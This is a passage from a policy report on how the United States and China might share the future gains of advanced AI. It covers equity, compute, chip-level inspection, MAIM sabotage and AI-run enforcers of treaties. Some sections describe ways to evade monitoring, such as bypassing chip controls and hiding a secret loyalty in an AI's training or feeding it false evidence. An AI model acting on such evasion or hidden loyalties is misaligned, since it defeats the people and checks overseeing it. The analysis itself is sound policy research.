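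They could instead let the shares depend on whether domination became possible. Suppose the United States puts the chance of this at 80 per cent and China puts it at 5 per cent. Under Critch and Russell's rule, with logarithmic utility and equal starting weights, the United States would get about 94 per cent of the resources if domination became possible, and China would get about 83 per cent if it did not. Both governments should be happy to sign. But if China turned out to be wrong, it would get only about 6 per cent of the resources in the one case where it needed the agreement's protection.

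## What would be shared?

So far, this report has treated a country's share of the future as a number of units out of 10,000. Negotiators would have to settle what the units are, when each side receives them and how to count them. They would also have to ask whether a country could keep its share after falling behind, since falling behind is what it wants to insure against.

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, a paper on how the United States could use the gains from AI in diplomacy, sorts what a country might share by its effect on the balance of power. Benefit-sharing leaves that balance roughly unchanged, while power-sharing makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the giver. The line between them is blurred. Money is normally a benefit, but a very large payment that the giver can never take back starts to resemble power-sharing.

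The proposal is mostly about sharing benefits. It is modeled on the Marshall Plan, in which American money and technology helped Western Europe recover after the Second World War and gave the United States stronger allies and new markets. But benefits might not persuade China to stop developing its most advanced AI. China could fear that the United States would break its promise and keep the technology, leaving China with little in return for a major concession. A recipient therefore has to consider both how much its share is worth and what it would still have if the giver changed its mind.

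### Money and equity

The leader could pay the follower a fixed sum each year or a percentage of the profits from AI. With a percentage of profits, the leader would pay nothing until the profits arrived, and could easily make them look small. A company can report low profits for years by reinvesting what it earns, and an army that uses AI makes no profit. A percentage of national income would be harder to avoid paying.

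*The IAEA Solution* explains a deeper weakness of money. If the leader pays in instalments, it has no reason to keep paying once the follower is too far behind to race. The follower can foresee this, so it turns down the deal. If the leader pays everything at the start, the follower can take the money and keep racing.

A government could instead receive equity in the organization that builds the AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a multinational project called "Intelsat for AGI". The original Intelsat was an international organization that set up and owned the global satellite communications system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents it as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance.

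The United States would own 52 per cent of the AGI project, and eight other founding members would own 15 per cent between them. Another 23 per cent would be for sale, and the last 10 per cent would be shared among the countries that agreed to stop training the most advanced models themselves. Half of this share would be divided equally among those countries and half by population. If every country qualified, China, with about a sixth of the world's people, would receive about 0.9 per cent of the project.

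In the earlier model, China's minimum at even odds was 1 per cent of all future resources with logarithmic utility and about 25 per cent with square-root utility. So even if the project came to own everything, the free shares alone would not be enough. China could buy more, but the country hosting the companies and data centres could still confiscate a foreign government's shares.

### Access to models

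An AI model is software, so the leader can give others a copy and keep its own. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, point out that this makes AI unlike territory or missiles. If each country always gave the other its newest model, neither could get ahead by having the best one. Goldstein and Salib do not think a promise alone would be credible, because either country could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one.

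The form of access matters as much as the model. A recipient that gets the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it on its own computers for as long as it likes. A recipient that only gets to send questions to the model over the internet can lose access at any moment. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists other ways for the giver to limit the risk:

- sharing models one to three generations old
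- sharing models that work only in one field, such as healthcare
- filtering the answers or monitoring how the recipient uses them
- limiting the speed or the number of copies that can run at once

All of these make sharing safer for the leader, but they also make the share worth less as insurance. Delays are especially misleading. If progress accelerates as in the earlier example, the capability gap created by a six-month delay can grow from twofold to nearly fivefold within five months. Negotiators could instead limit the gap itself, for example by requiring that the newest model never be more than twice as capable as the shared one, but both sides would need to agree on a measure of capability.

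*The IAEA Solution* suggests two simpler ways to define what the leader owes. The leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular discoveries on a schedule. The precedent for trading technology for restraint is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

In this model, sharing knowledge works better than sharing money because it keeps the follower close enough to resume racing if the leader cheats, which gives the leader a continuing reason to comply. The follower would not need to see everything, because a leader that hid a discovery would often have to keep it out of commercial products and lose the profits. But losing profits would do little to deter a government that expected the discovery to win it the race.

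### Computing power

If two countries have the same model, the one that can run far more copies of it is stronger. The number of copies depends on inference compute, the computing power used for running models, so a country with 10,000 times less could run that many times fewer copies. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the United States and China to split inference compute roughly equally.

The United States has nine times as much computing power as China, but it could agree to an equal split without giving up any of its existing chips. Suppose the United States has 9 units, China has 1, and the total triples to 30 within a year. If China got 14 of the 20 new units and the United States got 6, each would have 15. American computing power would still grow by two-thirds. But it would have tripled to 27 without the agreement, so the United States would be giving up 12 units of expected growth.

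Sharing computing power would reverse current American policy on chip exports. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls advanced chips the most important ingredient in AI and argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests a more cautious arrangement in which the recipient could use shared computing power to run existing models but not to train new ones.

The location of the chips also matters, because the United States could cut China off if China only rented computing power in American data centres. Chips in China would remain under Chinese control, though they would become obsolete within a few years if the United States stopped supplying new ones.

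### A fixed ratio of strength

The two countries could also agree to grow at the same pace. In Forethought's paper on early agreements, Moorhouse suggests that each could retaliate if the other grew too fast. This would work only if each could see what the other had, no single act of cheating could be decisive, and both cared enough about future cooperation. Neither country would hand anything over, but each year the leader would have to give up the chance to pull further ahead.

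Inspectors can count chips, but equal stocks of chips can produce very different results. At the recent pace of improvement in algorithms, a country whose algorithms were a year ahead would get about three times as much effective computing power as its rival from an equal split of chips, or 75 per cent of the total. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are often inaccurate. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, which would make the ratio of chips matter less and less.

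Small differences in growth also compound. If two equal economies grew at 30 and 25 per cent a year, the faster-growing one would have 69 per cent of their combined output after 20 years. The governments would have to correct the ratio every year or two, while the correction was still small.

Military strength may not need to be equal, since even a small nuclear force can deter an attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 preserved this kind of deterrence by limiting American and Soviet missile defences, so that each side remained vulnerable to the other. A similar rule for AI might guarantee that each country could disable the other's most important AI systems, even if one had many more chips.

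Another possibility is to let the follower catch up. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan gives China access to algorithms and time to get close to the frontier, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

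The earlier square-root model allows for deals between these extremes. A United States with a 90 per cent chance of winning would accept no less than 81 per cent of future resources, while China would accept anything above about 1 per cent. Military power may be harder to divide than money, because 15 per cent of it might be too little to deter an attack, whereas a country with 15 per cent of the money is comfortable if the total is large enough.

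### Claims to resources in space

If most future wealth comes from space, the two governments could divide it before anyone can reach it. Moorhouse mentions permits to capture a fraction of the Sun's energy and titles to parts of distant stars. Sunlight would be the easiest to measure, because any one per cent of it is much like another, while planets and asteroids differ in what they contain and how hard they are to reach.

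A right to bid for such resources would be poor insurance, because a country that had fallen to a tenth of its rival's wealth could buy only about a tenth as much. The agreement would have to allocate the claims directly and decide whether the owners could sell them. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and quickly sold theirs for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A government in economic trouble might likewise sell its share of the solar system long before it knew what that share was worth.

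Even a claim that nobody could sell would be hard to defend. A country without the spacecraft to reach a star, or to keep others away from it, would own the star only as long as the leading power respected its claim.

### Votes and vetoes

The powers could share control by voting in a joint body. The draft treaty for a pause, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the United States and China the first seats on an Executive Council that could later admit other powerful states. If every decision required both countries' consent, each would have a veto even if it fell far behind in AI.

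In Intelsat for AGI, votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If every share carried a vote, the nine would have 67 per cent of the votes, barely enough to pass a major decision. China could join but would not be a founder, because the proposal presumes that the United States would not accept it as one. Even if China bought all the shares on sale, it would have about 24 per cent of the votes and could not block a major decision alone.

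The plan therefore shares power between the United States and its allies far more than between the United States and China. Its safeguards would also suit a more equal agreement. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down. Each of the nine founders would hold part of the encrypted weights, and at least six would have to cooperate to decrypt them. If China held such a switch and part of the weights, it would not have to rely on the United States to count its vote.

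Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to develop AGI might turn into a world government, and recommends giving member countries fixed voting power. A country whose economy fell behind the others would then keep its share of the vote, which it could lose if votes depended on investment. Fixed votes can still lose their value if the important decisions move elsewhere. For instance, a veto over new models would not help China much if existing models were powerful enough to dominate it.

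### Guarantees of territory and political system

Some promises would leave neither side with less than it already had. For example, the United States and China could each promise not to overthrow the other's government. Forethought's project would similarly promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries outside it. *Sharing the AI Windfall* adds assurances about how a rival's party leaders would be treated, which might matter a good deal to the negotiators. A government could also promise to build AI that refuses certain commands that would threaten another state.

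Everyone would notice an invasion, but AI-written propaganda and secret support for an opposition movement are much harder to trace. Governments would also disagree about what counts as interference. A promise not to interfere is easy for the leader to keep until it wants to intervene, and by then the follower may be unable to resist.

The leader could strengthen the promise by sharing defensive technology, such as better cybersecurity or protection against biological weapons. *Sharing the AI Windfall* also lists missile defence, but sharing that is more questionable because a country that can stop retaliation can attack more safely.

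### One AI for both countries

Goldstein and Salib want to solve the problem of hidden models by making the world's best laboratory a joint American and Chinese one. A leading company from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, would merge to form it, and both governments would put their AI investments into it. The laboratory would build one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. Each country would run its own version on about half of the computing power, so the two would share both models and chips. The plan works only while the joint laboratory stays ahead of every secret project, and each government would have to give the laboratory talent and money that it could have used for a secret project of its own.

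In a comment on the forum post by Forethought and finm, OscarD made the more radical suggestion that the two countries build a single superintelligence to decide how to use the resources of space, with each country having some influence over its decisions. He worries that two separate blocs expanding into space could threaten each other, fight, or waste resources in a rush to claim them. A single system could trade off the two countries' values internally, and there would be no separate winner who could break the agreement.

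In his preferred version, the governments agree on some basic moral principles or a process of moral reflection, train the AI on many Western and Chinese texts, and let it decide. Each government presumably believes that its own values are right, so each expects careful reflection to favour them. This has the same flaw as Alice and Bob's bet on the colour of the cake, where both expected to get more than half, because at least one government will be disappointed. Either might also try to avoid disappointment by influencing the choice of texts and tests.

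The countries would hand over control before or during training, much earlier than they would hand over money or claims in space. They would also be relying on a single system. A country that had fallen behind would not need to defend its share if the system followed the agreed aims, but both countries could lose everything at once if it did not.

### How the options compare

| What is shared | What changes hands, and when | How to measure it | Could a country keep it after falling behind? |
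|---|---|---|---|
| Money or equity | Income, once AI earns profits | Company accounts or national income | Only what it has already received |
| Online access to models | Use of the leader's models, from signing | Gap from the leader's newest model | No, the leader can cut it off |
| Copies of models | Weights or research, as each generation appears | An agreed date or list of discoveries | Yes, but it may not get the next one |
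| Computing power | New chips, as factories make them | Counts of chips and data centres | For some years, if the chips are on its territory |
| Fixed ratio of strength | Nothing, but the leader limits its growth every year | Counts of chips and weapons, tests of software | Yes, while it can deter an attack |
| Claims in space | Rights to sunlight or territory, perhaps decades later | Easy for sunlight, hard for planets | Not without its own spacecraft |
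| Votes or vetoes | A say in decisions, once the joint body exists | Voting rules | Only if it also controls hardware or weights |
| Guarantees of territory and government | A promise of restraint, from signing | Easy for invasion, hard for covert interference | Only while it can make a violation costly |
| One joint AI | Control over the AI's aims, before or during training | Tests of how it behaves | Yes, if the AI follows the agreed aims |

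A follower is safest with things it physically holds, such as chips, model weights and weapons, but those are what a leader will least want to give. Money and promises are easier to obtain but depend on the leader's goodwill. A sensible agreement would probably combine both. Each side would hold enough hardware to make cheating dangerous and receive a large enough share of income or space to make the agreement worth keeping.

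### Formulas for resources that do not yet exist

A promise of 20 per cent means little until both sides know which resources it covers. In the early twentieth century nobody could legally own part of the radio spectrum, so a treaty that listed every valuable resource of the time would have left it out. American spectrum auctions have since raised tens of billions of dollars. Negotiators who list today's resources will probably also miss some of the most valuable ones. If they write "all resources" instead, the two sides will have to agree on the relative value of things as different as chip factories and stars.

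The countries could avoid some arguments over what each new resource is worth by dividing the resource itself. For an equal split, one country could divide it into two parts and let the other choose, so they wouldn't need to agree on a price. This would work for sunlight or chips but not for a single laboratory or a weapon that only one country can control.

The size of the total is just as uncertain. The table uses original calculations to compare three ways to write a follower's share. The last column shows what the follower would receive if the total were 10,000 units and the leader hid half of it.

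| Formula | Total of 1,000 | Total of 10,000 | Total of 100,000 | Leader hides half of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 500 units | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 20% of everything | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% of the first 1,000 units and 10% of the rest | 500 | 1,400 | 10,400 | 900 |

A fixed amount is the hardest to cheat on, but it becomes trivial if the economy grows enormously. A simple percentage grows with the economy, but it gives the leader the most to gain from hiding resources. The stepped formula is a compromise that suits a risk-averse follower, because it gives the follower a large fraction if the total is small and a smaller fraction as the total grows.

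The two governments may not need to divide everything. They could set a floor, so that the loser gets at least 10 per cent of the total. Or they could cap the agreement, dividing only a tenth of future resources equally and leaving the winner the rest. Moorhouse proposes a cap of this size for private deals, to limit the damage if people misjudge what they are giving away. The next table applies both ideas to the example with 10,000 units and even odds. For each, it shows the guaranteed amount that each side would value as much as the deal before knowing who will win.

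| Terms | Loser receives | Value with logarithm | Value with square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Equal split of one-tenth, winner keeps the rest | 500 | About 2,180 | About 3,590 |
| Floor of 10% for the loser | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Equal split of everything | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

With either utility function, the 10 per cent floor provides more than half of what an equal split would add to the value of the gamble. It also leaves the winner with 9,000 units, so the winner would have less to gain by breaking the agreement than under an equal split. A floor is therefore a more promising starting point. Nobody would have to declare a winner, since whichever country had more would top up the other to 10 per cent. But a country below the floor would lose 0.9 units of payment for every unit it produced itself, so it would have reason to hide its resources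 and little reason to build more.

An expiry date can make governments more willing to sign terms they barely understand. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Intelsat for AGI would start with temporary terms, with permanent ones due within five years after AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The winner might be known by then and could demand new terms, as with an agreement in stages.

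A better rule would keep the original shares in force until both sides agreed to change them. The weaker country could then refuse worse terms, but a country that profited from a mistake in the original agreement could also refuse to correct it. Moorhouse suggests letting a future AI model, agreed on by both sides, cancel a deal that it judges to have been badly conceived from the start. The governments would have to make sure that the model judged the deal only by what the signatories could have known at the time. Otherwise the winner could ask it to cancel the agreement simply because the winner had turned out not to need the insurance.

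## What would stop the winner from breaking the agreement?

An agreement to share the future is most attractive before anyone leads, but it has to hold after someone does. By then the leader no longer needs insurance against defeat, and it could double its resources by taking its rival's half. Forethought accepts in its paper that the usual penalties for breaking a treaty would not stop it. Sanctions work by cutting off trade and a bad reputation by driving away future partners, but a country that can dominate all others needs neither.

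### The commitment problem

In 1995, Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. One was the commitment problem, in which no higher authority can make a state keep a settlement it later has reason to break.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how far power has to shift before such a settlement fails. Suppose two states are equally likely to win a war today, but next year one of them will have an 80 per cent chance. A war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. By fighting now, the declining state can expect half of the remaining 80 per cent, or 40 per cent of the original total. If it waits, the rising state will be able to demand 64 per cent (80 per cent of the remaining 80), leaving it 36. A patient declining state therefore attacks now. Both would be better off if the rising state could commit to leaving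 its rival 45 per cent, but it would have no reason to keep that promise next year.

In Powell's model, patient states are sure to fight when:

Δ × (1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of victory, and d is the fraction that war destroys. In the example, 0.3 × 0.8 is 0.24, which is more than 0.2. If war would destroy half of everything, Δ would have to be above 1, which is impossible, so there is no incentive to attack early if war would be destructive enough.

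Powell found the same mechanism behind three kinds of conflict: preventive wars against a rising power, attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and disputes over things that are themselves a source of strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. An AI race could combine all three. One side might be rising fast, striking data centres first might work much better than striking second, and the chips the two countries were dividing would also determine who was stronger the next year. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. A weaker country that distrusted the agreement might therefore attack the stronger one rather than just refuse to sign.

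Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change their incentives when survival is at stake. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are somewhat more hopeful that the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They think the available measures would probably fail if an adversary were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it that way. But a real adversary would be unsure of both, and of whether such an advantage is even possible, so a modest increase in its confidence in US restraint might be enough to keep it from attacking.

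A power-sharing agreement requires more than that. A country may decide not to start a nuclear war because it expects to survive, yet have no reason to believe it will receive half of the future.

### Why gestures of goodwill prove little

Patell and Guest use a simple game to show why a government can't prove its sincerity by making a sacrifice in advance, such as scrapping some of its weapons. A government that secretly plans to dominate its rival needs to keep the rival calm until it has won, so it has as much reason to make the sacrifice as an honest government does. The sacrifice is also the same whether or not the government later breaks its word, so it doesn't change what the government will want to do after winning.

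A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise is better, but the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. In Forethought's example, a country certain of success would gain 5,000 units by taking its rival's half, while the two countries together own only 20 units today. Even if they deposited everything they own with a third party, the winner could forfeit all 20 units and still gain 4,980.

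Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that could grow with the economy. The United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to recover them by force, but it would have to overcome its rival and the host at the same time.

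A sincere promise could also become worthless if, by the time a government wins, it has new leaders or its leaders' ambitions have changed. Powell's model of domestic politics shows how a leader's own interests can lead to a war that is bad for the country. Suppose that the party in power controls 80 per cent of the state's resources and the opposition controls 20 per cent. The governing party has a 50 per cent chance of staying in power if there is peace and a 90 per cent chance if it fights a war and wins. Its chance of winning the war is 50 per cent. By Powell's formula, no settlement would satisfy both that party and the foreign rival unless war destroyed at least about 19 per cent of what they were fighting over.

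Laws can make a sudden change of policy harder. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could require the president to consult it before using force and could remove the exceptions that let a president delay telling Congress about covert operations. They warn that the wording would matter. One earlier bill covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but a strike by AI weapons might involve no service members and end sooner.

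### When a breakout is worth the risk

Even if nobody could punish the winner, the risk of failure might deter a government from trying a breakout, a sudden or secret attempt to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose a country holds 5,000 of the 10,000 units. If its breakout succeeds, it gets all 10,000, and if it fails, it is left with 1.

The winner faces the same choice as the earlier one between an equal split and the no-deal gamble, so the same thresholds apply. Breaking the agreement is better for the winner only if the chance of success is above about 92 per cent with logarithmic utility, or about 70 per cent with square-root utility. The rival can therefore deter an attempt if it has about an 8 per cent chance of defeating it in the first case, or 30 per cent in the second.

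The limit also depends on how much the country already has. The table shows the chance of success above which a breakout is worth attempting. Unless a source is named, the figures in the rest of this section are original calculations.

| Units held under the agreement | Logarithm | Square root | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 92% | 70% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 87% | 54% | 30% |
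| 1,000 | 75% | 31% | 10% |

A country with a small share has the most reason to break the agreement. One that accepted 10 per cent because it expected to lose, and then unexpectedly took the lead, would have much more to gain by breaking it than a country with half. Unequal terms that match the odds at signing may therefore be fragile if the odds change.

These limits assume that a failed breakout leaves the country with almost nothing. If it kept 2,500 units after failing, the limit for a country with an equal share would fall from 92 to 50 per cent with logarithmic utility, and from 70 to 41 per cent with square-root utility. If failure restored the old split, any chance of success would be worth taking. So an agreement needs a way to defeat a breakout and a way to penalise the attempt.

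Measures that are too weak to deter a breakout individually can be enough together. With logarithmic utility, a country that was 95 per cent sure of success would break out if it had nothing on deposit. It would hold back if succeeding also meant forfeiting a deposit worth about 2,200 units, which is less than half the deposit needed to deter a country certain to win.

### Growing in matched steps

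The two countries could try to avoid ever reaching the point where one of them could win in a single move. That is the aim of the matched growth that Moorhouse proposes, and game theory gives a condition for when the threat of retaliation would keep both to the agreed pace. Let c be what a country receives each year while both comply, t what it receives in each year of undetected cheating, and v what it receives each year after cooperation has collapsed. If the rival takes k years to react, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

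δ^k ≥ (t − c) / (t − v)

The discount factor δ measures how much a government values next year compared with this one. If c is 100, t is 140 and v is 60, the right-hand side is 0.5. The discount factor then has to be at least 0.5 if the rival reacts within a year, 0.79 if it needs three years, and 0.89 if it needs six.

Patience does not help once a violation can be decisive. If the cheater would still receive more than 100 a year after its rival reacted, the right-hand side would be above 1, and no δ could satisfy the condition. The steps therefore have to be small enough for the rival to recover from any single violation. That would be hard during an intelligence explosion. If AI capability doubled every month, a cheater could gain twelve doublings, a factor of about 4,000, between annual inspections, but only one doubling between monthly inspections.

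A model of Fearon's that Powell describes gives some support for small steps. One state repeatedly demands territory, and each gain makes it stronger. As long as small gains bring only small changes in power, the two states never fight. But the other state loses its territory, because conceding a little more is never worse than going to war.

Suppose that each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of what is in dispute, that a war would do the conceding side as much harm as losing everything in dispute for two years, and that both discount the future by 10 per cent a year. By Fearon's formula, the side making the demands can then take two more percentage points every year. Starting from an equal split, it would have 80 per cent after 15 years, and its rival would then rather give up the rest than fight. An agreement that lets small violations pass because they are not worth a crisis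 could end the same way, so the response to each violation has to do the responding side little enough harm that it will carry it out.

### Keeping both sides vulnerable

Retaliation works only if each country can still hurt the other. The best-known proposal for preserving that ability is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in March 2025. Under MAIM, each country watches the other's most advanced AI projects. If it sees the other trying to gain dominance, it sabotages the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those fail, with measures as severe as strikes on data centres. Neither country tries because each expects the other to respond this way.

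Under a power-sharing agreement, both countries could deliberately leave the data centres that run their most important AI systems open to attack, following the principle of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Moorhouse points out that a country would then need a much larger lead before it was worth breaking the agreement.

He also worries that the arrangement might be too fragile, because a country might be able to build the technology for a breakout in secret. Relying on sabotage has other weaknesses. There is no clear line between ordinary research and a bid for dominance, so a government might strike too early or too late. The leading country could spread its computing over many sites or bury it to protect it. An attack on data centres may delay a project without doing its owner much other damage. If a country would lose only some buildings and a year of work in a failed breakout, it will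 be willing to try with a far lower chance of success than 92 per cent.

Researchers disagree widely about whether states would carry out such attacks. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who consider preventive conflict most likely, and Burdette and colleagues among those who consider it least likely. A threat is dangerous when one government means it and the other thinks it is a bluff, because the second may cross a line that the first intends to defend.

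A less violent version would use software. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a scheme in which AI chips would need a regularly renewed operating licence, and each bloc could switch off much of the other's computing power by withholding its signature. A country that had fallen behind could use this veto to make the leader slow down or share its technology. But the leader might find a way to run its own chips without a licence, and could then withhold its signature to disable its rival's.

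### Inspections and chips that enforce rules

The same paper describes a small extra processor that would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could report what the chip was doing and, if the parties wanted, automatically block prohibited computations. With reporting alone, compliance would depend on each country's threat to abandon the agreement if its rival cheated.

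Automatic enforcement sounds safer, but the paper's authors, Onni Aarne and James Petrie, think that reporting alone would probably be more stable. They compare the two by asking which gives the first violator the smaller advantage. Keeping the agreement has a value of 1 in their model, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe has a value of 0. An agreement is stable if:

U × (1 − C) × w < 1

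Aarne and Petrie suggest a value of 1.5 for winning and a 10 per cent chance that the race after a breakout ends in catastrophe for both sides. With those numbers, the agreement holds as long as the first violator's chance of winning, if there is no catastrophe, is below about 74 per cent.

Their value for U is close to what square-root utility implies in Forethought's example, where winning is worth 1.41 times as much as an equal split. With linear utility it is worth twice as much, and the limit on w falls to 56 per cent. A greater danger of catastrophe makes the agreement more stable. By the authors' inequality, no chance of winning is high enough to justify a breakout once C is above 1 − 1/U, which is one in three if U is 1.5. (The paper gives this limit as 1/U, which is correct only if U is 2.)

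If chips only report violations, a country that catches its rival cheating can start racing the same day, so w stays close to 50 per cent. If chips enforce the rules, a violator that has secretly learned to bypass them can race while its rival's chips are still restricted. For example, if it takes one month to detect the cheating and six more to remove the restrictions, the violator gets a seven-month lead instead of a one-month lead. Enforcement would be better if a few hours of prohibited work could win the race or cause a disaster, but the paper doesn't treat that as plausible at present.

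Reporting is also dangerous because both countries would hold large numbers of unrestricted chips. If the agreement collapsed, they could go straight into a very fast race. Aarne and Petrie note that the threat of such a race might deter cheating, but it would also make any failure worse.

#### Whose chips would both sides trust?

Each government would suspect the other of hiding a weakness in the design. Some people believe the US National Security Agency hid weaknesses in two encryption standards. The two blocs could each supply one of the control processors and require their outputs to match, so that a hidden flaw in one would not be enough to defeat the controls. They could also put one bloc's casing inside the other's.

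Inspectors would then have to check that factories built what the designers agreed on. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in every thousand. If a factory slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one. The chance would be 99 per cent with 5,000 compromised devices, but only 10 per cent with 100. Sampling would therefore probably reveal an attempt to build a large secret data centre. It would be much less useful against someone trying to copy a powerful model out of the system, who might need only one compromised device.

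The rules would also need updating as the technology changed. In the basic design, every major power has to sign each update, and an update expires after perhaps three months, so no country can quietly keep using old rules. If the powers cannot agree on a new version, a majority can extend the existing one. But if the United States and China are the only parties, a majority means both, and either could shut down all the chips by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, a country could agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Adding a third party, such as a group of smaller states, would avoid both problems, but the two governments would then depend on a vote they didn't control.

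### AI systems that bind their own government

A government could also try to make itself unable to break the agreement by handing control of some important systems to an AI that applied the agreed terms. The AI would watch the government's conduct and, if it found a violation, disable weapons or data centres the government needed. The rival would inspect the system to confirm that it worked. Moorhouse suggests that such systems could also retaliate automatically against the other side, in proportion to the violation. He compares this with Dead Hand, a Soviet system for launching nuclear weapons in retaliation, but thinks AI could be far less crude.

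Parts of this have simpler precedents. Patell and Guest mention the electronic locks that keep soldiers from firing nuclear weapons without authorization, and the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If any party reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But the locks restrain soldiers, not the state that owns the weapons, and the sanctions still relied on other countries to apply them.

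Patell and Guest consider several ways AI systems could enforce an agreement. A developer could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how its model should behave. A weapon could be built to fire only after an enemy attack, or only outside a certain area. A first strike could trigger a switch that cut power to the attacker's own military data centres. All of these need a machine that can detect whether someone has broken the rules, and both countries would have reason to fool it. When they negotiated over what should count as an attack, each would favour a definition that it secretly knew how to get around. A limit on location would be easier to enforce than a ban on first strikes, because the weapon would only need to detect its own position.

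The harder problem is making the AI obey the agreement rather than its owner. Nobody can yet build a model that reliably refuses forbidden requests, and someone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its safety training. Even if a model followed the agreement, a government could use it to develop ordinary-looking technology useful for dominating others, or to build a successor without the restriction. To prevent such a successor, every generation of the AI would have to refuse to help build one that lacked the same rule. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely difficult. They also think it could be dangerous, because many safety researchers want people to be able to correct an AI's goals, and a restriction that its own government could never remove would work against that.

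*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that the ability to make credible commitments can be used for harm as well as good. A government that could bind itself to share resources could presumably also bind itself to attack unless its rival gave in, and the rival would have as much reason to believe the threat as the promise.

### A joint enforcer

If neither country trusts a system the other controls, they could build one together. Moorhouse imagines an impartial, AI-run military force strong enough to deter either side from breaking the agreement. He acknowledges that nobody has managed this with human soldiers because whoever captured such a force would control everything. But he hopes the two countries could design an AI whose motives were easy to verify and impossible to tamper with.

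The force could be weaker than both countries combined. If it were as strong as each of them, a country that broke the agreement would face the force and its rival together, at odds of two to one. The force would face the same odds if it turned against the two countries. But a country that captured the force would have a two-to-one advantage over its rival, so the force would give each country a new way to win.

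A country might capture the AI without an invasion by hiding a secret loyalty in its training, bribing or threatening the people who maintained it, or feeding it false evidence of a violation by the other side. Joint design would let each government check the other's work, but the AI would still be hard to verify for the same reasons a national AI is. If both governments had to approve every correction, the one that benefited from a flaw could refuse to fix it. If neither could make corrections, both would have to live with any mistake they had made at the start.

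The AI might also have aims that neither country gave it. A government desperate to avoid defeat could accept even a very dangerous enforcer. In the earlier example, a government with logarithmic utility would accept a 45 per cent risk of catastrophe to escape an even chance of defeat, and one with square-root utility would accept a risk of up to 29 per cent.

### Merging important functions

The countries could instead integrate so closely that separating would hurt each of them. European states gradually merged their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, their currencies, partly so that they would depend on one another too much to fight. Moorhouse suggests that the United States and China could likewise centralize functions that both now perform, and mentions Goldstein and Salib's related idea of a joint AI laboratory.

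Separation would deter a country that was certain of success only if it destroyed at least half of the total, since the winner would otherwise end up with more than its 5,000 units. Losing a little shared trade would do far less damage than that. The loss might be large enough if neither country could make advanced chips or run its economy without the other, but the stronger one could use AI to replace what its partner supplied. Dependence would then protect the agreement only until the leader no longer needed its partner, and the other country might still be dependent. Each would also want the most valuable facilities on its own territory, where it could keep them after a split.

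### Renewing short agreements

Short agreements require less trust because each covers only a limited period or set of resources. They can also encourage good behaviour, since a country that cheats may lose the next agreement. But this incentive disappears near a known end date. If both countries expect no further agreement after year 20, neither has a reason to behave well in year 20, which weakens the reason to behave well in year 19, and so on back to the beginning.

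A rolling term would keep the agreement from ending suddenly. If it always had ten years left to run and either side could refuse the next one-year extension, both would have a decade's warning. But a winner could still ignore the remaining ten years, so short agreements still need one of the other mechanisms to enforce them.

### Breaking out in secret

Almost every mechanism fails if a country can prepare a breakout without its rival noticing. Patell and Guest point out that an inspector has to establish both that a country's declared AI systems cannot or will not help it dominate others and that it has no powerful undeclared systems. The second is especially hard to prove, because an inspector would also find nothing if those systems were well hidden.

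Speed also makes the agreement harder to enforce. Suppose that inspectors have a 5 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret project, and that discovery is enough to defeat it.

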